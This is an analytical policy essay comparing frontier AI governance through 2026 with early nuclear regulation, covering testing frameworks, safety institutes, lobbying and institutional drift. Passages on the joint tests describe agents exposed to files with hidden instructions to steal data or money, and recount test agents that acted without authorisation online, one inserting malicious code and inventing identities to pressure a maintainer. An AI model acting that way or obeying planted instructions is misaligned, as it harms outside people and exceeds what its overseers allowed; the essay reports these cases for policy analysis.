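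The order makes every step voluntary for the developer and rules out its use to create a compulsory licence. Its threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The White House finished the framework by the August deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). Two months is very quick for a new testing system. But officials decided not to publish the framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft.

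Outsiders know about the framework mostly through unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but officials have not clearly defined those terms. It seems to leave out models whose weights anyone can download, which would exempt the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Smaller American developers fear that customers will prefer rivals' "government-approved" models. A developer's own staff may face limits on using a model while the government reviews it. If so, the framework covers internal use, which most AI rules barely address.

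On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not released the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later refused to give key papers to a non-profit that had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, despite an agreement the two sides had reached that month.

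The most detailed criticism comes from the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The order spreads the work of building the benchmark across several departments, but the NSA director makes the final decision, and all the officials the order tells the director to consult work for the same president.

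The Federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the standards, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and not on money from AI companies, so they would be better at resisting pressure from developers than from the government.

The 2026 framework is partly secret but lacks the full legal control that accompanied nuclear secrecy in the 1940s. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether companies are cooperating or what happens when they don't.

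### The order that took two models offline

The government had a stronger power than the framework suggests. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, it used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer.

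Officials feared that someone could "jailbreak" the models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards). Anthropic replied that the government had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, that the technique had uncovered a few minor software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge the risk. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

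Anthropic announced on 30 June, 18 days after the ban, that the government had lifted it. Bove reports that the company also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release. The government thus obtained "voluntary" access from a company whose main products it had just shut down. Other developers could infer that they might face a similar ban if they declined. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and the September request that developers withhold new models from the British institute fits that description.

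This episode complicates the scores for legal power. The US AI centre still cannot stop a model, but its parent department can sometimes do so in an afternoon. But export-control law is a poor substitute for a regulator. It restricts foreign access whether or not a model is dangerous, and it worked here because Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones. It also gave the company no published standard to meet. Anthropic itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with clear and transparent procedures.

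### What companies set up for themselves

Private owners can create institutions without waiting for a legislature. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, 238 days after ChatGPT's release and three months before Britain announced its institute. The Forum publishes work on testing and safety practices, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

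The nearest nuclear equivalent to the Frontier Model Forum took decades to appear. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island and 34 years after Hiroshima. But the institute inspects and grades plants, and insurers pay attention to the grades. The Forum has no such power over its members. The utilities acted quickly after one company's accident threatened the whole industry. The AI companies formed the Forum without that pressure and gave up much less.

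### What companies lobby against

Companies that own a technology have the money and a reason to fight rules on it. TIME later reported that in September 2022, two months before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI told European officials that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves. The final AI Act did not classify them as high-risk in themselves, but it set separate rules for them.

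OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it a month later. Nobody knows how much the companies' opposition mattered, since some politicians and academics also disliked the bill. But the weaker law that followed dropped several of the duties developers had opposed.

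Executive Order 14409 had a similar history. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model, but Trump abandoned it in May, according to Tom's Hardware. Tech Jacks Solutions summarises press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted 14 days, and that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks personally lobbied Trump before he withdrew the draft. The White House has not confirmed this. If the reports are right, the 30 days in the final order were a compromise, and the companies helped decide how long the government could inspect their models.

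AI companies and their backers are spending more on politics. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Much larger sums go into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that prefers light federal rules to state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly.

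Some of the money goes to supporters of regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safety rules. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework in June, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. A company can speed up a law this way while also steering it towards duties the company already meets.

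Some lawmakers want to stop depending on the companies' consent. Roll Call (2026) describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make reviews of advanced AI mandatory and assign them to the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's weapons plants.

### The lags beside civilian reactors

A fair comparison needs both nuclear cases. Weapons control after 1945 is closer to frontier AI in the scale of harm people fear, but the legal task is more like civilian licensing after 1954, when the government also had to regulate companies that owned what they built.

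The table uses the date each power took effect. The third column starts with the 1954 Act because it first allowed companies to own power reactors.

| Power | Weapons programme, from Hiroshima | Private reactors, from Hiroshima | Private reactors, from the 1954 Act | Frontier AI, from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable duties | 1.4 years | 9.1 years | 0 days | 258 days (China), 3.1 years (California), 3.7 years (EU) |
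| Inspection by legal right | 1.4 years | 9.1 years | 0 days | 3.7 years (EU) |
| Licence before use | 1.4 years | 9.1 years | 0 days | None in the US or EU after 4.0 years |
| US law on who pays for a major accident | – | 12.1 years | 3.0 years | None after 4.0 years |

The government's early monopoly on nuclear technology makes AI regulation look fast by comparison. California could enforce duties on frontier developers after 3.1 years, while the AEC could not license private power reactors until nine years after Hiroshima. There were no private power reactors to license during those nine years, so the lag reflects how long the government kept its monopoly and should not be counted as slow regulation.

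Counting from the start of private ownership reverses the result. American companies never ran power reactors without a licence, because the law that allowed private reactors also required licences. The first American law on catastrophic AI risk did not bind companies until more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Counting from June 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, raises the lag to 5.6 years for California and 6.1 years for the EU.

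The zero in the table makes the AEC look slightly faster than it was, because the agency took another 1.4 years to publish detailed rules. But companies couldn't build reactors until those rules were out, so the wait delayed construction without exposing anyone to an unlicensed reactor. With AI, companies keep releasing models while a law is delayed.

This difference explains much of the resistance to AI licensing. In 1954 Congress offered companies a business they had been shut out of, and they accepted licences as a condition of entry. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies that are already in business to get licences for new versions of products that hundreds of millions of people use.

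## Allowing for how many countries act at once

While Congress argues about licences, twelve other governments (counting the European Union as one) have set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies. Nuclear governance also involved several countries early on, though most people picture it as starting in one. The United States was the only country with the bomb until August 1949, but several others had atomic institutions within months of Hiroshima.

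### Atomic bodies outside the United States

| Country | Step | Date | Lag from Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Special Committee on the bomb | 20 August 1945 | 14 days |
| France | Atomic energy commission (CEA) | 18 October 1945 | 73 days |
| New Zealand | Atomic Energy Act | December 1945 | About 4 months |
| United States | Atomic Energy Act | 1 August 1946 | 360 days |
| Canada | Atomic Energy Control Act | 31 August 1946 | 1.1 years |
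| Britain | Atomic Energy Act | 6 November 1946 | 1.3 years |
| India | Atomic Energy Act | April 1948 | 2.7 years |

Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge of the Special Committee, which directed all Soviet work on uranium. In France, Charles de Gaulle's provisional government made Frédéric Joliot-Curie the scientific head of the CEA, six years after his team refused to join Szilard's pact on secrecy. The CEA was to develop atomic energy for science, industry and defence, and to study how to protect people from its destructive effects.

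New Zealand's law, which put uranium under state control, came before the American one. Canada's law created a board that could license dealings in nuclear materials. Britain's law gave ministers the power to demand information, inspect premises and license the production of atomic energy. These were binding powers of the same kind as the AEC's.

Australia also passed a law in 1946, and Sweden appointed an atomic committee in late 1945. At least nine countries therefore had an atomic body or law within three years of Hiroshima. Over the same length of time, about eleven places set up AI institutes or equivalents, so AI's lead in the number of governments acting is small.

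The early atomic bodies existed mostly to build technology, whereas the AI institutes test what companies build. They also spread for different reasons. The American law of 1946 ended the wartime exchange of information with Britain and Canada, so British scientists had to repeat work they had already helped the Americans do. The AI institutes spread because governments openly copied one another.

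### Institutes in Asia, Europe and elsewhere

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the order in which the first institutes appeared. The table adds later institutes and omits the British and American ones.

| Place | Opened, announced or decided | Lag from ChatGPT | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | 1.2 years | New institute |
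| European Union | February 2024 | 1.2 years | AI Office, also a regulator |
| Singapore | May 2024 | 1.5 years | Existing research centre with a new role |
| Canada | November 2024 | 2.0 years | Coalition of existing bodies |
| South Korea | November 2024 | 2.0 years | New institute |
| India | January 2025 | 2.2 years | Coalition of existing bodies |
| France | January 2025 | 2.2 years | Coalition of existing bodies |
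| China | February 2025 | 2.2 years | Coalition of existing bodies |
| Australia | November 2025 (announced) | 3.0 years | New institute |
| Germany | June 2026 (decided) | 3.5 years | Virtual body run by two existing agencies |

Kenya belongs on the list too, though its office is harder to date. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) notes that Kenya is the only African country in the institutes' international network.

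A coalition is quick to create because its members already exist. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe a Chinese example, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. The association debuted at a side event of the Paris summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry.

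Its main job is to represent China in talks abroad. It doesn't test models itself, but some of its members do, and their tests include whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the Chinese authorities began building their own safety benchmark in July 2026. The benchmark addresses concerns including data leaks and false answers.

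Germany took longer. It signed a statement supporting such institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but its National Security Council did not decide to create one until 8 June 2026. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small core of the institute was working inside the cybersecurity and network agencies by early August. The government has yet to settle the institute's permanent legal form, location and full range of subjects.

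### The International Network and its joint tests

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. According to NIST's fact sheet, the United States became the first chair and hoped to avoid "a patchwork of global governance". The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) described its members as technical organisations. The network has no authority over companies or its own members.

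The network completed its first joint test in time for the launch. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it added invented facts when answering from a supplied text. They found that small differences in how institutes ran a test could greatly affect the results.

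Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, in February 2025, on two more downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Members translated 6,000 prompts to check whether the models' safeguards worked equally well in ten languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) reported that automated grading had shown broadly similar results across languages. Human reviewers then found mistakes in that grading, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

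The third test, in July 2025, examined agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* gives results for two unnamed models in nine languages. In their best languages, one model behaved safely in about 57% of tasks and the other in about 35%. The highest rate in an earlier test of ordinary conversation was about 99%, but that test used different models and topics.

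AI graders disagreed with human graders on 23% to 28% of the agent tasks. In a separate cybersecurity test, the agents ran into faults in the test software on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated their ability.

These findings about measurement are useful, and they are what the network wanted. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) states that test results and model capabilities were not the main focus. The exercise's nearest nuclear parallel is the IAEA's first inspection, in Norway in 1962. Both gave the inspectors practice, and the AI institutes got theirs 15 years sooner, counting from the public shock in each case. But an agreement gave the IAEA the right to inspect.

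### What parallel work gains

Institutes can reuse one another's methods. In the second joint test, all members used Inspect, the British institute's software, and agreed in advance on how to prompt the models, which saved time in comparing results. Institutes can also divide up work that none of them could do well alone. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third test, and members checked the answers in languages their own staff spoke.

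Sharing mistakes also helps. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet, as Wählisch (2026) describes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute had given the agents internet access and wasn't actively monitoring them. It published an account of what happened, so newer institutes can avoid the same error. But as more institutes run such tests, there are also more places where a test can go wrong.

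Work can also continue when one government becomes less involved. The United States helped lead the first joint test, contributed some analysis to the second, and is not listed among the participants in the third. Britain took over as coordinator in December 2025, when the members also dropped "safety" from the network's name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

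*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the network "has frayed" because the United States withdrew from joint testing. This seems true of the tests but less true of the whole network. The US AI centre hosted the December meeting, and NIST (2026) said it would keep using the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". By July 2026 the network still had its original ten members and had completed its first guide to good testing practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

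Members can also cooperate in pairs. In October 2026, Britain and Canada agreed to share more information on frontier risks and to explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

### What it costs

Cooperation takes up the time of the few officials who understand AI. CSIS points out that the network, the G7, the UN, the OECD and the standards bodies all draw on the same small group. If a government has a dozen specialists, meetings can take up much of their year.

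Governments that copy an institute also copy its weaknesses. Germany modelled its institute on Britain's and gave it no regulatory role. Wählisch warns that the German institute could produce impressive research that changes nothing unless there is a formal way to pass test results to an authority that can act on them. Copies can also leave out concerns that shaped the original. Singer and colleagues found that when France and India announced their institutes, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control, one of the concerns behind the first institutes.

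Different countries may also end up with conflicting rules. A developer that has to prove its model safe by ten measures in ten countries will spend more on paperwork, and perhaps no more on safety. It may also move its work to wherever the rules are weakest.

Nuclear governance had this problem as well. Euratom provided some inspection of its own members sooner than the IAEA could, but it also delayed a common system.

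### One agency or a regime complex

In political science, a regime is a set of principles, rules and decision-making procedures that states share on a subject. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions on one subject, with none of them in charge. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that AI would get a regime complex rather than the single agency resembling the IAEA that OpenAI's founders had proposed. Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, similarly describes the current arrangements as new and partly overlapping.

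The case for leaving it that way is that one body can fail without bringing down the rest. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, compare AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection breaks. They accept that some efforts will duplicate others, but see this as a natural experiment in which approaches work. They also think a central agency would get bogged down in bureaucracy and in rivalry between the United States and China.

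The comparison with the internet works well for research, where one institute can take over if another stops studying a risk, but badly for legal power. Institutes in other countries, however many there are, cannot make up for the lack of a legal power to stop a developer in California.

Backovsky and Bryson (2023), in *Going Nuclear?*, argue for learning from the IAEA, which they consider one of the most effective international organisations. They also describe a weaker body, the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France led in creating and which began work in 2020, over two years before ChatGPT. At American insistence, its terms ruled out developing high-level norms or policy, and its steering committee read this as a ban on studying governance at all. At a 2022 meeting in Tokyo, members spent much of their time trying to persuade one member to admit another country, and failed.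 Bryson was one of the partnership's experts, so this criticism is partly first-hand. The OECD absorbed much of the partnership's work in 2024.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) uses the history of other international regimes to compare a single central body with fragmented governance. A single body is more efficient, has more political weight, and can stop countries from choosing whichever forum suits them. But it may be slow and hard to change, and the stricter its rules, the fewer countries will join. The paper concludes that a good central body would be better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one could be worse. It recommends watching for now to see whether the existing bodies begin to coordinate themselves.

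The two designs could also come one after the other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the institutes first learn to run tests together and share sensitive results securely, and that an international agency then grow out of their network. The IAEA's inspectors also gained experience gradually, which supports the plan. But the IAEA began with a treaty that both the United States and the Soviet Union had joined, while the network has no treaty and does not include China.

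A rival organisation now makes a single agency harder to imagine. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil and ten African countries. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, but the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

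By signature dates alone, AI got its first intergovernmental organisation more than seven years faster than nuclear technology got the IAEA. Its founders signed 3.6 years after ChatGPT's release, whereas states signed the IAEA's statute 11.2 years after Hiroshima. But the United States, home to most frontier developers, is not a founding member. Without the United States, the organisation can spread expertise and AI tools among its members, but it cannot oversee American developers.

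### Where the leverage lies

Thirteen governments, including those of Britain and the United States, have an AI safety institute or equivalent. How many of them have a frontier company in their jurisdiction depends on how strictly one defines the frontier.

| Test | Places that pass | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Home to the developers of the very best models | United States | 1 of 13 |
| Home to a developer less than a year behind | United States, China | 2 of 13 |
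| Home to a first signatory of the Seoul company commitments, or to a major laboratory of one | United States, China, Britain, Canada, France, South Korea, European Union | 7 of 13 |

China passes the second test because of its open models. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The third test is generous. Britain counts because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although DeepMind is American-owned, and Mistral counts for both France and the EU.

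By the stricter tests, at least eleven of the thirteen institutes have no frontier company in their own country. Of the other two, China's doesn't test models, and the American one tests them only by agreement with the companies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither Washington nor Beijing has clearly given one body the authority to evaluate frontier models. In August 1949, by contrast, only one country had the bomb, and the AEC had all six powers used earlier to score institutions.

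A government without an AI developer of its own can still have leverage through its market or its control of supplies, neither of which depends on having a safety institute. The EU's leverage comes from its market, since the AI Office can restrict any model on sale there. Most of the advanced chips used for AI come from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines from one Dutch company. Belgium had similar leverage in the 1940s because its colony in the Congo had the world's richest uranium ore.

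Countries without any of these advantages have to persuade those that have them. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to promote worldwide safeguards against losing control of AI, but that it needs the support of the United States and China.

### Counting each body once

A list of AI institutions can grow quickly without any new institution appearing. The network is the clearest example. It consists of ten bodies and one agreement to cooperate, but a careless author could count 20 achievements by listing the ten members, the network itself, its meetings in San Francisco, Paris, Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul, its three joint tests and its guide to good practice.

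Some bodies also fall under several headings. The EU AI Office is a regulator, a testing body and a member of the network. Germany's institute could appear in a timeline four times: when the government signed the Seoul statement in 2024, when it decided to create the institute in June 2026, when the first staff were working in August, and when it formally announced the institute on 31 August.

To allow for many countries acting at once, the comparison should list each body once, dated from the day it starts work. A network of listed bodies should also appear once, as an agreement among them, with its meetings and tests treated as evidence of what it does rather than as separate entries. Historians already count the IAEA as one agency, although seventy states had signed its statute by the end of October 1956.

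## Checking whether institutions keep their purpose

Listing each body once, from the day it started work, still assumes that it kept doing the work that qualified it for the list. The AEC had every power in the earlier scoring table, but its five commissioners were also responsible for making nuclear power succeed, and they often used those powers gently.

The AEC's dual mandate was written into its founding laws. An institution's drift toward promotion is harder to spot because it can happen without any change in the law.

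### The AEC's two jobs

The 1946 Act required the AEC to develop atomic energy as well as control it, and put weapons ahead of everything else. The 1954 Act widened both duties by requiring the AEC to encourage companies to build reactors, license those reactors and protect the public from them. From 1955 the AEC gave companies free research and waived fuel charges for demonstration plants, and its own staff then judged whether the plants were safe.

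The two duties came into conflict in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. In June, the AEC's safety advisers wrote that nobody had enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe at that site. The AEC issued a construction permit in August anyway and said the company could settle the doubts before running the plant. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, but little radiation escaped the plant.

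Congress oversaw the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee wrote nearly all nuclear legislation, so critics of the AEC had no other committee to turn to. Several of its leading members came from states with large nuclear laboratories. Most wanted more reactors built sooner, and some thought the AEC was promoting them too slowly.

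The committee did not always side with the AEC. Senator Clinton Anderson's fury over the Fermi permit led to the openness rules in the Price–Anderson Act. But those rules did not cover every study. In 1964 and 1965 the AEC updated its estimate of deaths from the worst possible reactor accident, raising it from 3,400 in the 1957 study to as many as 45,000, mainly because reactors had become much larger. The AEC did not publish the update until 1973.

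The AEC tried to keep its two jobs apart. In 1961 it gave its regulatory staff their own director, and in 1963 it moved them to a separate office in a Washington suburb. But the director still answered to the same commissioners, and the division that developed new reactors controlled most of the money for safety research.

### How the AEC lost its regulatory job

A law that took effect at the start of 1970 required federal agencies to weigh the environmental harm of their decisions. Under the AEC's rules for applying it, licensing boards did not have to consider effects such as hot water discharged into a river unless somebody objected. Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's reading of the law made "a mockery of the Act" and ordered the agency to review the environmental effects of each plant for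 itself.

James Schlesinger became the AEC's chairman a few weeks later and decided not to appeal. In October he told an industry meeting that the AEC should act as "a referee serving the public interest", and that companies would have to fight their own political battles. This change of attitude came 17 years after Congress gave the AEC the job of licensing private reactors.

The dispute over emergency cooling did more damage. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In late 1970 engineers in Idaho tested this on a small model, and most of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The tests showed that the AEC had been licensing large plants without good evidence that their emergency systems would work. The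 model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that those systems would fail.

The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971 and opened a national hearing on them in January 1972 that took 125 days. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics, questioned the AEC's witnesses, and several experts from the AEC's own staff and laboratories admitted that they doubted the rules. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory, shared some of those doubts. He later recalled Representative Chet Holifield, a leader of the Joint Committee, telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his post in 1973. At the end of that year, the AEC tightened the rules. Among other changes, it lowered the highest permitted temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

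By then both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted to separate the two jobs. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, 28 years after Truman signed the law that created the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and a new energy research agency took the rest. Safety was only one reason for the split. The 1973 oil embargo also helped the reformers, because it made the White House want a single agency for all energy research.

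Separation did not solve the whole problem. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Many of its staff had come from the AEC and kept their old habits.

### The double task of the IAEA

The IAEA also has a dual mandate, which it has never given up. Its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Law and Ho (2023) ask in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance* what designers of AI institutions can learn from this pairing.

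Promoting civilian nuclear technology helped the IAEA make inspection acceptable. Most countries had no bomb and no reactors in 1957, so they would have had little reason to join an agency that offered only inspectors. Under the 1968 NPT, countries that gave up nuclear weapons likewise kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. An international AI agency might also have to choose whether to promote the technology it inspects, since poorer countries have asked for access to AI at every recent summit.

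The bargain has a drawback. Two studies cited by Law and Ho, one by Matthew Fuhrmann and the other by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. Brown and Kaplow looked at the IAEA's own assistance and found the link in projects related to making or processing nuclear fuel. Countries that already wanted a bomb may have been keener to ask for such help, which could explain part of the link.

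The IAEA's conflict between promoting and controlling nuclear energy was milder than the AEC's because national regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors. Over time, its work has also shifted towards control, with safeguards growing from roughly a tenth of its regular budget in 1970 to more than a third in recent years. The IAEA's case shows that a body with both duties doesn't always end up favouring promotion.

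### Four changes of name

None of the AI safety institutes began with as strong a formal duty to promote AI as the AEC had to promote nuclear power. The worry is that they will drift from their original purpose, and it grew when institutes began dropping the word "safety" from their names.

| Body | Date | New name |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | 14 February 2025 | AI Security Institute |
| US AI centre | 3 June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
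| International network | 8 December 2025 | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| US AI centre | Autumn 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after it refused to sign the Paris summit statement. The government said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, and it gained a team to study criminal uses of AI. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), which dates the change a month too early, calls the result a "broader mandate", which is also accurate because the institute took on new subjects.

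The American explanation was very different. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The old institute had never issued a binding standard, so he had none to remove, but his statement showed the staff and the companies what the new leadership disliked.

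The network described its renaming as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, especially testing methods, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Its three joint tests showed that members had already been working almost entirely on these methods.

The last name in the table is the least informative because it reflects President Trump's September order on the term "Super Intelligence", and the centre's official duties stayed almost the same.

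### The US centre's difficult year

The centre lost two directors in 2026. The first was hired and fired within days in April. The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Between the two departures, the administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models could do, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). In August, members of Congress started asking about the missing reports.

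*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News on 8 November, gives the fullest account. Two former government officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The centre had no permanent leader, and the head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was filling in. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and critics feared that political appointees might alter or bury findings the industry disliked. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

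The centre did not stop publishing entirely. On 17 July, five weeks after the reported order, it released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page study of a Chinese model. On 24 November, two weeks after the Associated Press story, it asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for example in making a weapon. NIST's list of AI news also includes a guide to handling incidents while training and testing models, issued under the centre's latest name.

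The centre therefore still publishes methods and studies of Chinese models, but its reports on leading American models seem to have stopped. The GLM-5.2 study gives a little indirect information about the American models, since it rates the Chinese model's overall ability as similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

### Five tests for drift

A change of name may mean nothing. A narrower remit means that a body works on fewer dangers but still tries to limit them. Drift means that its effort moves towards helping the technology spread. Five kinds of evidence help to tell these apart:

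- Mandate text: do the body's official duties now include helping the industry, and do they come before its duties on safety?
- Budget shares: how much of its money and staff time goes to limiting dangers?
- Reports published: does it still tell the public what it finds, including about the most important models?
- Unwelcome findings: has it recently published something that the companies it works with would have preferred to keep quiet?
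- Reporting lines: can someone whose job is to promote the technology change or block its findings?

An institution's mandate is the easiest sign to check but also the easiest to misread, because an agency can drift while its official text stays the same, or keep its purpose after the text changes. Publishing unwelcome findings is the best evidence that an institution has kept its purpose, because one that had drifted would be reluctant to publish them but could easily write a new mission statement.

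| Test | AEC, early 1970s | British institute, December 2026 | US AI centre, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate text | Promote and regulate | Study and reduce serious risks | Test for security risks, help industry, oppose foreign regulation |
| Budget shares | Mostly weapons and reactor development | Mostly testing and safety research | No public breakdown |
| Reports published | Worst-case study withheld until 1973 | Still reports on leading models | Methods and Chinese models |
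| Unwelcome findings | Mostly from critics and dissenting staff | Yes, as recently as December | Few about American models |
| Reporting lines | Regulators and promoters under the same commissioners | Ministers who also want growth from AI | Commerce Department and, informally, the White House |

### The British institute

The argument that the British institution has drifted from its purpose relies mostly on its change of name and the politics around it. The government announced the change as part of a plan for economic growth, and on the same day it agreed with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services. A department that hopes to buy a company's products has a reason to judge them less strictly.

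The institute's work since then suggests that it has kept its purpose. In July 2025, five months after the change, it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Britain founded the institute partly because of that concern, and a body meant only to help the industry sell products would have had little reason to fund such research. The institute also published its own account of the agent test that went wrong in July 2026.

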